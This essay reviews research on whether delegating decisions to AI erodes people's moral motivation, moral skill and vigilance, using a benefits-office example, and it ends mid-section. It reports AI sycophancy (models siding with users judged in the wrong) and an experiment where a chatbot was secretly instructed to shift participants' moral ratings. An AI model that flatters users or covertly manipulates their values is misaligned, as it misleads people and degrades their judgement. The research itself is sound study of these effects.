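The most direct evidence on what happens to people's motivation when they stop using AI comes from Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*. In four online experiments, 3,562 participants each did two work tasks in a row. The tasks included writing a Facebook post, drafting an email and, according to Fortune (2025), reviewing a subordinate's performance. Some people used AI for the first task and did the second alone, while others did both alone. According to Gülen (2025), in *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring?*, the last experiment added a group that worked alone and then with AI, and a group that used AI both times. After each task, participants rated their motivation, boredom and sense of control.

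When people went from using AI to working alone, their interest and enjoyment fell by an average of 11 percent and their boredom rose by 20 percent. People who worked alone both times stayed about the same. On a seven-point scale, an 11 percent drop would take someone from 5 to about 4.5. These figures come from the researchers' summary for managers, which the American Association for Physician Leadership reprinted. AI improved the first piece of work, but people who had used it did no better on the second.

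These findings cover only how people felt within the same session. Wu and colleagues did not measure what participants intended to do later, or whether they put off or avoided similar work the next day.

### Was it only the contrast?

The 11 percent drop is measured from people's motivation while working with AI a few minutes earlier, not from their motivation before they had used it. Suppose someone's usual interest in writing emails is 4.5 out of 7, and AI raises it to 5 by doing the tedious parts. When she goes back to writing alone, her interest drops 10 percent, but only to its usual level. To rule this out, researchers need to compare her interest in the second task with that of people who never had AI.

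Wu and colleagues think a different kind of contrast is part of the explanation. They suggest that AI takes over the most demanding and stimulating parts of a task, and that ordinary work then feels dull by comparison. If so, people might really be less interested than if they had never used AI, but the effect should fade as they get used to working alone again. Measuring interest again a week later would show whether it does.

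According to Gülen, people who went from working alone to using AI also lost motivation. This makes the simplest version of the contrast explanation less likely, because if AI just made tasks more enjoyable, these people should have gained motivation. Perhaps people dislike having to switch between the two ways of working, in either direction.

The results also fit poorly with the idea that AI harms motivation by reducing autonomy. People felt less in control when they used AI, but their sense of control rose when they went back to working alone. If lost autonomy had been the main problem, their motivation should have recovered too.

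### Enjoying the work and caring about it

A lasting drop in enjoyment would not be a drop in moral motivation. The benefits officer may find hardship letters tedious and still stay late to write one because a family will lose its heating if she doesn't. Nobody in Wu and colleagues' experiments had to give anything up for someone else, so the results can't show whether participants would have become less willing to do so.

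Enjoyment could still affect how people behave. An officer who likes her work may make a few extra phone calls for claimants without feeling that she is sacrificing anything, and stop when the work becomes boring. Claimants would be worse off, but the remedy would be to make her work more interesting rather than to appeal to her conscience.

It is also unclear whether AI causes this effect or whether any capable helper would. *Human-AI interaction in the workplace* (Corgnet, Fumagalli and Rezaei, 2025), a registered trial, may help answer this. It randomly assigns people to design a book cover with either another participant or ChatGPT, and measures their intrinsic motivation. The trial may run until 2029, and it too is about enjoyment of creative work.

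### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured behavior in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Participants worked through a series of problems, some with an assistant based on GPT-5 and some without. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem. Their pay didn't depend on their answers and there was no penalty for being wrong, so the researchers treat skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

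| Experiment | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people) | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design (585 people) | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168 people) | 8% | 1% |

The difference was statistically significant in the first and third experiments but not in the second. The first experiment has a serious flaw because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and people with the assistant could ask it for the answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, so the remaining people without AI were probably more able on average than the AI users. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank to three percentage points, which could be due to chance. So the evidence that AI makes people give up sooner is weaker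 than the paper's title suggests, although the difference was in the same direction in all three experiments.

In the second experiment, people who had used the assistant mainly to get answers skipped 13 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints skipped 5 percent. The two groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and people who wanted to finish quickly may have been more likely both to ask for answers and to skip problems later.

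Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone starts to feel like more effort. The AI users also solved fewer of the final problems, so they may have skipped more because they had had less practice and expected to fail. Some may just have been annoyed at losing the assistant. Skipping a fraction problem harms nobody, so the effect may not extend to moral decisions. The researchers measured skipping immediately after 10 to 15 minutes of work, and they say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

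### Flattering advice and apologies

Research on advice about personal conflicts comes closer to moral motivation. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI to agree with or flatter people too much. The 11 AI models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier, endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When the forum's users had agreed that the poster was in the wrong, the models still sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

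Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict and read an AI-written reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their lives with a flattering or a critical AI. All participants then rated how right they thought they were, and how willing they were to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their behaviour. The flattering replies made them 28 and 21 percent less willing to make amends in the two experiments with imagined conflicts, and 10 percent less willing in the one with real conflicts.

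These ratings are intentions that participants reported in the same session. Participants also wrote a letter to the other person, which is the closest the study came to measuring action. Half of those who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those who had received critical ones. Writing an apology is harder than choosing a number on a scale, but it is still easy if you don't have to send it. This analysis was also exploratory, so it needs repeating.

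The experiments had no neutral condition, so these results don't show that people became less willing to make amends. If people without any advice would have been just as reluctant to apologise as those who used the flattering AI, then the flattering AI did no harm and the critical one did some good. Cheng and colleagues had considered a neutral reply, but found that people often took it as mild approval.

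Flattery may also have changed what people believed rather than how much they cared. The people it made less willing to apologise also became more convinced that they were right, by 25 percent in the real conflicts. Someone who is ready to apologise when she is at fault may not do so if an AI has persuaded her that she isn't. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which fits this explanation. A better test of motivation would ask people to make amends when they admit they were wrong.

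The effect doesn't seem to depend on the adviser being a machine. In one experiment, an AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs and told others that an AI had. Participants thought better of the supposed human, but flattery affected their willingness to make amends about equally either way. AI may matter here mainly because it flatters people more often than their friends do.

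### Three weeks with a flatterer

A single conversation can't show how regularly seeking this kind of advice affects people. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where bad advice could do some harm, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone.

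People with the flattering AI were less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), but they spent about as much time with others. The two groups didn't differ significantly in intellectual humility. The flattering AI gave more self-centred advice, and people reported stronger intentions to follow it. Following that advice could lead people to behave worse even if their motives haven't changed.

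These are all self-reports, and the study didn't follow people after they stopped using the AI, so it provides little evidence about lasting effects. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,099 people that included the neutral comparison missing from Cheng and colleagues' work. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to a flattering AI blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to a neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other side. This slightly strengthens the case that criticism caused much of the difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, although blaming someone less isn't the same as being willing to apologise to them.

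### Fairness with real money

A few experiments have tested whether dealing with an AI affects how people treat others afterwards. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, told some players that their choices would train an AI to play the game. These players held out for fairer splits, even when it cost them money. They continued to do so after the researchers told them that their choices no longer trained the AI, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account from the researchers' university, WashU.

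This study measured what people did, and their behavior stayed changed after the cause was removed. The change was also encouraging, since teaching an AI left people more willing to pay for fairness. But teaching an AI gave players a reason to think harder about what was fair, whereas people who delegate a decision to an AI have less reason to think about fairness at all. Kool explains the lasting change as a habit. If he is right, delegation could also create habits, possibly worse ones.

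*AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2024) reports four experiments with 2,425 participants. People who had received an unfair share from an AI were less likely to act for others' benefit in a later decision than people who had received one from a human. For example, they were less willing to punish someone else for behaving unfairly. The effect also appeared when participants had real incentives and made the later decision in a different context.

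These participants were subject to the AI's decisions, like the claimants in the benefits office rather than the officer. The comparison is also hard to interpret, because being cheated by a person may make people angry enough to punish the next cheat they meet. If so, the AI's victims were behaving as they normally would. *AI-induced indifference* also had no fair or neutral AI to compare with the unfair one, as *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* points out, so it can't separate the effects of unfairness from those of dealing with a machine.

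### The missing experiment

No published study appears to measure people's moral behaviour before, during and after they delegate decisions to an AI. Vicente et al. (2025) note that even the long-term effects of using AI in general have received relatively little attention. But researchers already have most of the methods needed for such a study. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* describes an experiment in which people responded to unfair offers before and after a learning phase. Each offer appeared to come from a different stranger, so a grudge against one person couldn't explain any change. Replacing the learning phase with delegation to an AI would give a basic version of the missing study.

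A fuller version could last several weeks. Each day, participants would choose whether to keep a few dollars or give up some of it to help a real person who needed it more. Everyone would decide for themselves in the first week. The researchers would then randomly assign participants to keep making their own choices, hand most of them to an AI, or hand most of them to another person. Later, everyone would decide for themselves again.

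Including a human delegate would show whether any effect comes from AI or from delegation of any kind. For a fair comparison, both delegates should make the same choices, most simply by repeating what each participant did in the first week. This would also prevent participants from copying a delegate who was more selfish or more generous than they were.

Participants would still make one choice in five themselves during the weeks of delegation, so that the researchers could also detect a loss of motivation that ended when the delegation did. Here are some invented results, showing how often people gave up money when they made the choice themselves:

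| Group | Before | During | First week after | Three months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept deciding | 60% | 58% | 55% | 55% |
| Delegated to a person | 60% | 52% | 50% | 54% |
| Delegated to an AI | 60% | 50% | 44% | 47% |

Subtracting the decline among people who kept deciding gives the lasting effect of each kind of delegation, in percentage points:

AI: (47 − 60) − (55 − 60) = −8

Person: (54 − 60) − (55 − 60) = −1

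In this example, motivation mostly recovers after people delegate to a person but stays lower after they delegate to an AI. If both groups had recovered within three months, the results would look more like a contrast effect or a temporary habit. If both had stayed equally low, the problem would be delegation itself, and replacing the AI with a human assistant wouldn't solve it.

A fourth group could take a break from the experiment during the delegation weeks. If these people also became less generous, the likely cause would be making fewer moral choices rather than delegating them. Including both easy and difficult choices would help separate a loss of motivation from a loss of skill.

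An experiment like this would be expensive but practical. If it measured each person's final behaviour with a single choice, it would need roughly 600 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a lasting difference of 8 percentage points. Measuring repeated choices would reduce that number. Keeping people involved for weeks also seems feasible, since 84 percent of the AI users in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study completed all 12 conversations.

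## Does moral skill fade when AI does the judging?

After months of delegating moral decisions to an AI, people could be just as willing to do what they think is right, but worse at working out what is right. Vallor's argument for expecting this is well known, but researchers have hardly tested it. Most of the debate is therefore about how people learn to judge well.

### Practice, automation and virtue

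Vallor's argument has three premises:

1. People acquire moral skill through repeated practice in real situations.
2. AI that takes over moral decisions removes much of this practice.
3. Virtue depends on moral skill.

If all three are true, handing moral decisions to AI makes it harder for people to become virtuous.

Besides practice, Vallor's account of moral skill requires good examples to follow, some basic motivation, and enough cognitive and emotional resources (Hovd, 2023, *Tools of war and virtue*). A new recruit at the benefits office might have a kind senior colleague to learn from and a wish to help, but still not develop the skill because the AI makes the decisions.

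Vallor's examples include new media, social robots and automated weapons. She thinks soldiers can't acquire virtues such as courage in a classroom or even a simulator, because only real war is so unpredictable and has moral consequences that last a lifetime. She also argues that supervisors need more experience and practical wisdom than those they supervise, and asks what future supervisors of autonomous weapons will have to offer if they have never fought. Such a gap in experience might take years to appear. A benefits office could rely on officers who learned the job before the AI arrived, and discover what newer recruits never learned only when those officers retire.

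Vallor describes moral skill as a scaffold for virtue, which also requires reliability and the right motives. Hovd doubts that moral skill is a separate foundation for virtue. Aristotle says that a virtuous act requires knowledge, the right motive and a stable character, but it doesn't follow that people develop these separately. If they develop together, an officer who stopped caring about claimants might also stop noticing what matters to them, and researchers would struggle to tell a loss of skill from a loss of motivation. But Hovd thinks Vallor's argument doesn't depend on this, since Aristotle held that people acquire virtues, like skills, through practice.

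The premise about practice is more debatable. Humanising Machine Intelligence's *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, a description of an Australian National University research project, discusses whether people could learn moral judgement purely intellectually. If so, an officer who studied and discussed difficult claims might keep her skill without deciding any. The project's philosophers expect most people would still need experience, because good judgement requires sensitivity to morally relevant details.

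They describe another way to lose moral skill. People tend to defer to automated systems, which often give verdicts without reasons. Suppose an AI replaced a country's high court and ruled without explaining its decisions. Lawyers would try to predict its rulings instead of thinking about the reasons behind them. The benefits officers might likewise get better at guessing which claims the AI will refuse, but worse at judging which ones it should. This is less of a danger with language models that can explain their verdicts, if officers read the explanations.

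Even an AI that leaves the difficult cases to people could weaken their skill. Humanising Machine Intelligence points out that people learn to handle unusual cases by dealing with simple ones. An officer who only ever saw the files the AI couldn't decide would face the cases that need the most skill without having learned on simpler ones.

### Becoming a recipient of moral decisions

Danaher's *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* raises a broader worry about both skill and motivation. Philosophers call someone a *moral agent* if they can understand moral rules, act on them and take responsibility, and a *moral patient* if others can wrong or benefit them. Most adults are both, but Danaher thinks AI could make them behave more like patients, passively receiving the benefits of decisions made elsewhere. He compares moral agency to a muscle that weakens without exercise,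 and expects people to become less able and less willing to act as moral agents.

In one of Danaher's examples, an algorithm recommends denying someone welfare because of possible fraud, and an official who can't understand or challenge the recommendation goes along with it. Danaher thinks the official still exercises some agency, but hardly any moral agency.

Danaher accepts that people who hand one activity to machines, such as driving, could use their moral agency elsewhere, and might even use it more. He worries about losing several areas of life at once, because machines may replace people at work, officials may follow algorithms they can't question, and people may rely on AI assistants in their private lives. His argument therefore depends on a forecast that AI will spread through all these areas and that people will let it make the moral decisions in each. People already use AI a great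 deal, but they can do so without handing over moral decisions, as when someone finds a partner through an app but still decides how to treat them.

### Can people get enough practice elsewhere?

Hovd's main objection is that Vallor treats military virtue as a separate kind of virtue, which people can develop only in war. If military courage is just courage in a particular setting, a reasonably good person already has most of what they need. They would have to learn how war works, but not right and wrong from scratch.

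Hovd offers two reasons to prefer this view. Most soldiers see too little combat to form moral habits from it alone, so their training must build on virtues they already have. And if only people with experience of war could judge it, civilians would be unqualified to oversee the armed forces.

Vallor and Hovd both discuss Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot in the Vietnam War. In 1968, when US soldiers were massacring hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai, Thompson landed his helicopter between the advancing troops and the people fleeing them. Hovd points to his life before the army. His family valued integrity and condemned the racism around them in Georgia, and he had been a boy scout and active in his church. Hovd suggests that someone with this background might be able to supervise autonomous weapons well. But Thompson also had military experience, and other Americans at My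 Lai had surely been scouts or gone to church too.

Another of Hovd's examples is more convincing. In 2004 Paul Scharre, then a US Army Ranger, was with a sniper team in Afghanistan when a girl of five or six walked towards them with some goats. She was reporting their position to Taliban fighters, so the laws of war allowed the team to shoot her. Nobody on the team suggested it. They hardly needed combat experience to know that shooting her would be wrong.

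Some moral judgements are harder, and how well ordinary life prepares people for them depends partly on whether moral skill is one ability or many. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes practical wisdom as a "meta-virtue" that helps people recognise what matters, weigh it, and choose between conflicting actions. Someone with this general ability could exercise it at home and still have it at work. But Wood and Rebera also think good judgement depends on experience and well-trained intuitions, and people may need to develop these separately for each kind of work.

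The case of the man in hospital seems to require both. Anyone who has looked after a sick relative would understand why he missed the deadline. But it takes experience of the job to suspect a hospital stay from a gap in the paperwork, or to know which rule allows a late payment. An officer who stopped deciding claims might therefore keep her sense of fairness but become worse at applying it to them. People also get little practice in ordinary life at refusing money to a stranger who needs it, or at being equally fair to forty strangers in a row.

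Researchers could test how general the skill is by asking officers to judge both hardship claims and disputes between neighbours. If officers who had used the AI got worse only at judging claims, that would suggest that ordinary life maintains the rest of their moral skill.

### When the institution changes

Hovd thinks AI is more likely to cause moral deskilling by changing institutions than by depriving individuals of practice. He compares this to rule changes in basketball. When the National Basketball Association widened the area near the basket to limit the dominance of very tall players, those players became less effective without losing any ability. Similarly, people's moral judgement may stop being good enough when the institution they work for changes.

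Hovd's main example is the American use of drones. Drones made air strikes cheaper and removed the risk to pilots, so the United States could carry out more of them. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that nothing about the technology broke the laws of war, and that the country had used air strikes against enemy leaders since the Second World War. Hovd replies that this ignores scale, including what it is like for civilians to live with armed drones constantly overhead. An operator who considers one strike at a time may never see this problem. He therefore thinks the greater danger is among military leaders, who are responsible for the whole campaign.

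Something similar could happen with benefits if AI made reviews so cheap that the city reassessed every claimant each month instead of once a year. Each review might be fair, but claimants could still live in constant fear of losing their money. The officers could judge every file well without noticing that fear.

Calling this deskilling is a stretch, because nobody has lost a skill through lack of practice. It could also happen alongside the loss that Vallor describes. Hovd is less worried about that loss, and sees little problem with professionals' ethical knowledge moving into technology and institutional rules, as long as the institution keeps it. But Humanising Machine Intelligence gives a good reason to keep some of that knowledge in people. Moral norms change, while AI that learns from past data tends to reproduce past values, so someone needs enough moral skill to update the AI.

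### Which skills are worth keeping?

AI might also give people time to develop other moral skills. Humanising Machine Intelligence suggests that people could be more involved parents if robots did the shopping and cooking. AI could help people practise moral reasoning, if developers designed it for that purpose. But employers may use the time AI saves for other things. In the benefits office, the city used that time to have the officer approve forty decisions a day instead of making twelve.

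*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes that we worry only about losing skills that support individual or collective autonomy. These include the ability to make informed decisions throughout life, the skills needed for democratic decision-making, and capacities that AI can't simulate. On this view, forgetting how to vacuum a floor wouldn't matter much, but relying on a language model to choose whom to date would. Two of the paper's four arguments concern unhealthy dependence on AI and what would happen if an electromagnetic pulse disabled it.

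The proposal does little to narrow the worry about moral decisions, because it lists moral cognition among the capacities that AI can't simulate. That claim is also debatable, since AI can already give moral advice that people find persuasive. If it couldn't, fewer people would want to hand it moral decisions.

### How much evidence is there?

There is very little direct evidence for any of these positions. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* gathered 937 papers, of which 584 reported empirical research. Only 21 of the empirical papers were about modern AI, and these relied heavily on self-reports and mostly dealt with abilities such as critical thinking and creativity. The review also included only papers about harms, so it can't show whether AI does more harm than good.

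*Deskilling dilemma*, a 2026 medical article, is typical of researchers' writing on moral deskilling. It warns that doctors who rely too much on AI may become worse at recognising when its suggestions conflict with a patient's values or interests. This is plausible, but the article doesn't measure whether it happens.

### The colonoscopy study

The most discussed measurement of professional deskilling comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. They used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work in the three months before it arrived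 with their unaided work in the three months after. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer.

| | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. It remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

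However, the study makes only one of the two comparisons that the test of the benefits officer requires. It compares the doctors with their own earlier work, but not with doctors who worked through the same months without AI. Poland suspended its colon cancer screening programme in January 2022, so during those months the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and performed almost twice as many colonoscopies as before. The doctors may have been more tired or rushed, and the extra patients may have had fewer adenomas.

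The results with the AI on give another reason for caution. AI usually helps doctors find more adenomas, but these doctors found slightly fewer with it than they had found without it a few months earlier. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Busier doctors or healthier patients would explain why the later detection rates were low both with and without AI, but deskilling could also have lowered both.

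The drop was also uneven. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 men's fell only from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. About two-thirds of the overall drop came from these five women, who had started with an unusually high rate. Such rates tend to fall towards the average even if nothing has changed, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened at the clinics that started with the highest rates. However, detection fell at all four clinics and for most of the individual doctors.

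### Did the doctors lose skill?

Even if the AI caused the drop, lack of practice probably doesn't explain it. The doctors still performed 648 unaided colonoscopies in the second period, only about a fifth fewer than in the first, as well as hundreds with the AI. They averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a few months. They say this to rule out a change over time that had nothing to do with AI, but the same argument makes rapid deskilling unlikely too.

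Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI. This would be closer to a loss of motivation or vigilance than a loss of skill. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping them look for polyps. This habit could carry over to days without the AI. Doctors might be able to break it fairly quickly, but patients would be worse off until they did.

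Another study found no drop in unaided detection. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a single centre for three years after it installed AI in half its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 patients examined with AI and 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Doctors who already found adenomas in at least a quarter of their patients got better at finding them without AI. The other doctors' unaided detection didn't change significantly.

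*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about this study, points out that the study included no beginners and that some of the researchers had helped develop the AI. But the study lasted much longer than the Polish one, so it should have had a better chance of detecting any steady decline in doctors' skill caused by using AI. A prospective trial would be more informative than either study. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites one that Pedersen and colleagues published in 2026 on how AI affects learning and deskilling among doctors with different levels of experience.

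### From polyps to moral judgement

Colonoscopy depends on noticing, which is also part of moral skill. A doctor has to spot a small growth in a moving image, and the benefits officer has to spot a hospital admission in a long file. If working with AI makes experts worse at spotting things on their own, the same might happen to her.

But the colonoscopy results can't show whether AI weakens people's ability to weigh moral considerations or act well on them. A doctor looking for growths doesn't have to decide whose interests matter more, or how to break bad news to someone frightened. Examining the tissue also shows whether a growth is an adenoma, but no such test can confirm that refusing a claim was unjust.

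Research on pilots is slightly more relevant. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. These abilities resemble moral judgement more than spotting a growth does. But pilots can usually agree afterwards on what went wrong, while two officers might disagree about a claim without either lacking moral skill.

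### Can AI change people's moral judgements?

Some experiments have measured moral judgements directly, but they tested whether AI could influence people, not whether people lost skill. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong to rate, on a nine-point scale, how immoral certain actions were, such as a manager promoting a relative who had performed badly. Participants then discussed four of these situations with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings, and had neutral conversations about four others. The chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. Participants rated the situations again straight afterwards, and 47 of them rated them once more about two weeks later.

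| | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (same 47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

The changes lasted two weeks, but participants' views on how much to punish people changed much less consistently. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, so they may not have noticed the attempt to influence them.

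The design makes it hard to tell how much of the change came from the chatbot. It always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and very high and very low ratings tend to move that way anyway when people rate something twice. The neutral conversations don't fully control for this, because shifts in high and low ratings could have cancelled each other out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. A chatbot that pushed some participants away from the middle would be a more convincing test. The experiment also had no human persuader, so it can't show whether a chatbot changes people's minds more than a friend would.

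The other experiment tested whether people would go along with an AI's answers to moral dilemmas. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people in Russia 18 dilemmas, most of them about whether to sacrifice one person to save several others. A control group gave their answers without hearing anyone else's. Other participants first heard answers from a group of people on a video call, an AI that gave only its answer, or an AI that also gave a sentence or two of reasons. On 12 of the dilemmas, the researchers deliberately used answers that went against what most people would choose. The other people on the call were actors, and both AIs were recordings of a robotic voice.

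Participants who heard the group averaged 1.12 on an index where lower scores mean more conformity, compared with 1.23 for those who heard the AI with reasons and 1.56 for those who heard the AI without reasons. Adding reasons made the AI considerably more influential. This is slight evidence against the idea that AI is most dangerous when it gives verdicts without explaining them, although people may defer more to a system they use every day.

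It isn't clear that participants found the reasons themselves convincing. One recording said that, under the principle of double effect, an action's permissibility depends on its intent instead of its outcome. This sounds philosophical, but isn't enough to determine which option to choose. Some participants may have followed the AI because it seemed to have thought about the question. Venerina and colleagues could test this by giving some participants a good argument and others an equally long but irrelevant one. People with strong moral skill should respond much more to the good argument.

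### Changing your mind is not losing skill

People can change their moral judgements without becoming worse at making them. Teng and colleagues' chatbot made some participants stricter about one situation and more lenient about another, which suggests that they were responding to what it said about each one. Listening to arguments and sometimes changing your mind is part of good judgement. The danger is that a persuasive AI will convince people of a bad view, which can happen even to someone with plenty of moral skill.

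Psychologists have a standard way to separate a change in someone's standards from a loss of ability. Suppose the benefits officer reviews a set of refusals without any AI and flags the ones she thinks are wrong. Researchers count how many of the wrongful refusals she flags (hits) and how many of the justified ones she flags by mistake (false alarms). They then calculate how well she can tell them apart, known as d′ ("d-prime"):

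d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A higher d′ means that she is better at telling wrongful refusals from justified ones. These results are invented:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| After an AI persuades her to be tougher on claimants | 60% | 3% | 2.1 |
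| After she loses skill | 60% | 20% | 1.1 |

In both of the later cases, she misses twice as many wrongful refusals as before. After the AI persuades her, she also flags fewer justified refusals by mistake, so she can still tell the two apart as well as ever but is less willing to object. After losing skill, she flags more justified refusals by mistake. Teng and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish persuasion from lost skill, because it measured only whether ratings went up or down.

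### How to measure moral skill

This method requires refusals that are clearly right or wrong. Researchers could use cases on which experienced officers and claimants' representatives independently agree, although this would leave out the most controversial ones. They could also create pairs of files that differ in only one detail. The officer should treat a man who missed the deadline because he was in hospital differently from one who forgot it, but she should treat two claimants the same if only their surnames differ.

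Researchers need a separate test of whether officers notice what matters in a case, because a question such as "Does his illness excuse the delay?" already points it out. They could give officers a file and ask what else they would want to know before deciding. To test whether officers can act well on their judgement, researchers could have them phone an actor playing a distressed claimant. People who don't know which officers used the AI could then rate the calls.

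These tests would need the same comparisons as the test of motivation. Paying everyone well for accurate answers would help ensure that a poor result wasn't just due to a lack of effort.

Humanising Machine Intelligence proposes a simpler experiment, in which people make moral decisions with no automation, some automation or full automation, and then get a chance to cheat on another task. This would be a useful test of motivation, but it would show little about whether people had become worse at judging difficult cases, because most people already know that cheating is wrong.

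## Do people who supervise AI stay vigilant?

A benefits officer can care about claimants and be good at judging their cases, yet still approve a wrongful refusal because she wasn't reading closely. Vigilance can lapse in an afternoon, whereas moral motivation and skill probably take months or years to decline. Researchers have also studied vigilance for much longer, because people were supervising automatic machinery decades before modern AI.

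### How attention slips

Suppose the AI wrongly refuses one claim in every hundred. The officer reviews forty claims a day, five days a week, so she sees two wrongful refusals a week. If she catches one and misses the other, the AI appears to her to make one mistake in 200 claims, which is half its real error rate. She trusts it more, checks less closely and catches fewer mistakes, so the AI seems even more accurate.

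Reading forty files a day is also tiring. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who constantly have to approve an AI's actions stop paying attention to what they are approving. It also says that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own view. An officer who reads "refuse" at the top of the screen may spend her few minutes on the file finding reasons why the AI is right, or may not open the file at all if she is in a hurry.

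People also lose track of work they no longer do themselves. When the officer decided claims on her own, she knew by the end of a phone call what had gone wrong and which papers were still in the post, but now she has only a summary. Psychologists call this up-to-date grasp of events *situation awareness*. An expert who loses it still has her skills and might need only ten minutes with the file to catch up, but an overseer rarely has that long. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a longer-term version of the problem as an "irony of automation". Machines take over the routine work, and people have to handle emergencies with too little practice.

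### The cockpit experiments

The classic experiments on automation bias come from aviation. In the late 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, students using it missed the problem far more often than students without it. Many also followed the aid when reliable gauges in front of them showed it was wrong.

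Psychologists call these errors of omission and commission. The officer makes an error of omission if the AI doesn't mention a hospital admission and she never finds it. She makes an error of commission if the AI recommends refusal and she agrees, even though the hospital's letter is the first page of the file.

People can also trust a machine too little. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would lead to better decisions. An overseer can therefore do harm by interfering too much. In some of the experiments that researchers cite as evidence of inattention, participants also often interfered needlessly.

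### Missing an error or letting it pass

An officer who approves the refusal of the man in hospital may have missed the letter, which is a failure of attention. Or she may have seen it and approved the refusal anyway to avoid twenty minutes of paperwork, which is a moral choice that depends on her own norms and those of her office. Deciding not to open the file is in between, because how hard to look is partly a moral choice.

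Researchers could separate these failures by pointing out the error to some officers. Suppose one group reviews 100 planted wrongful refusals and approves 60. A similar group gets the same files with the hospital letter highlighted, and approves 15. About 45 of the first group's 60 approvals then came from missing the letter, and about 15 from seeing it and approving anyway. The 15 would probably include some honest disagreements about the rules. That figure could also be too low, because an officer who sees the highlighting knows that somebody else has seen the letter and might ask why she ignored it.

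Participants in Krügel and colleagues' experiment left a machine's mistakes uncorrected when they profited from them, so they were probably letting the errors pass deliberately. Most other experiments count only how often people accept a bad recommendation, so the reason they accept it has to be inferred.

### Recruiters with a better AI

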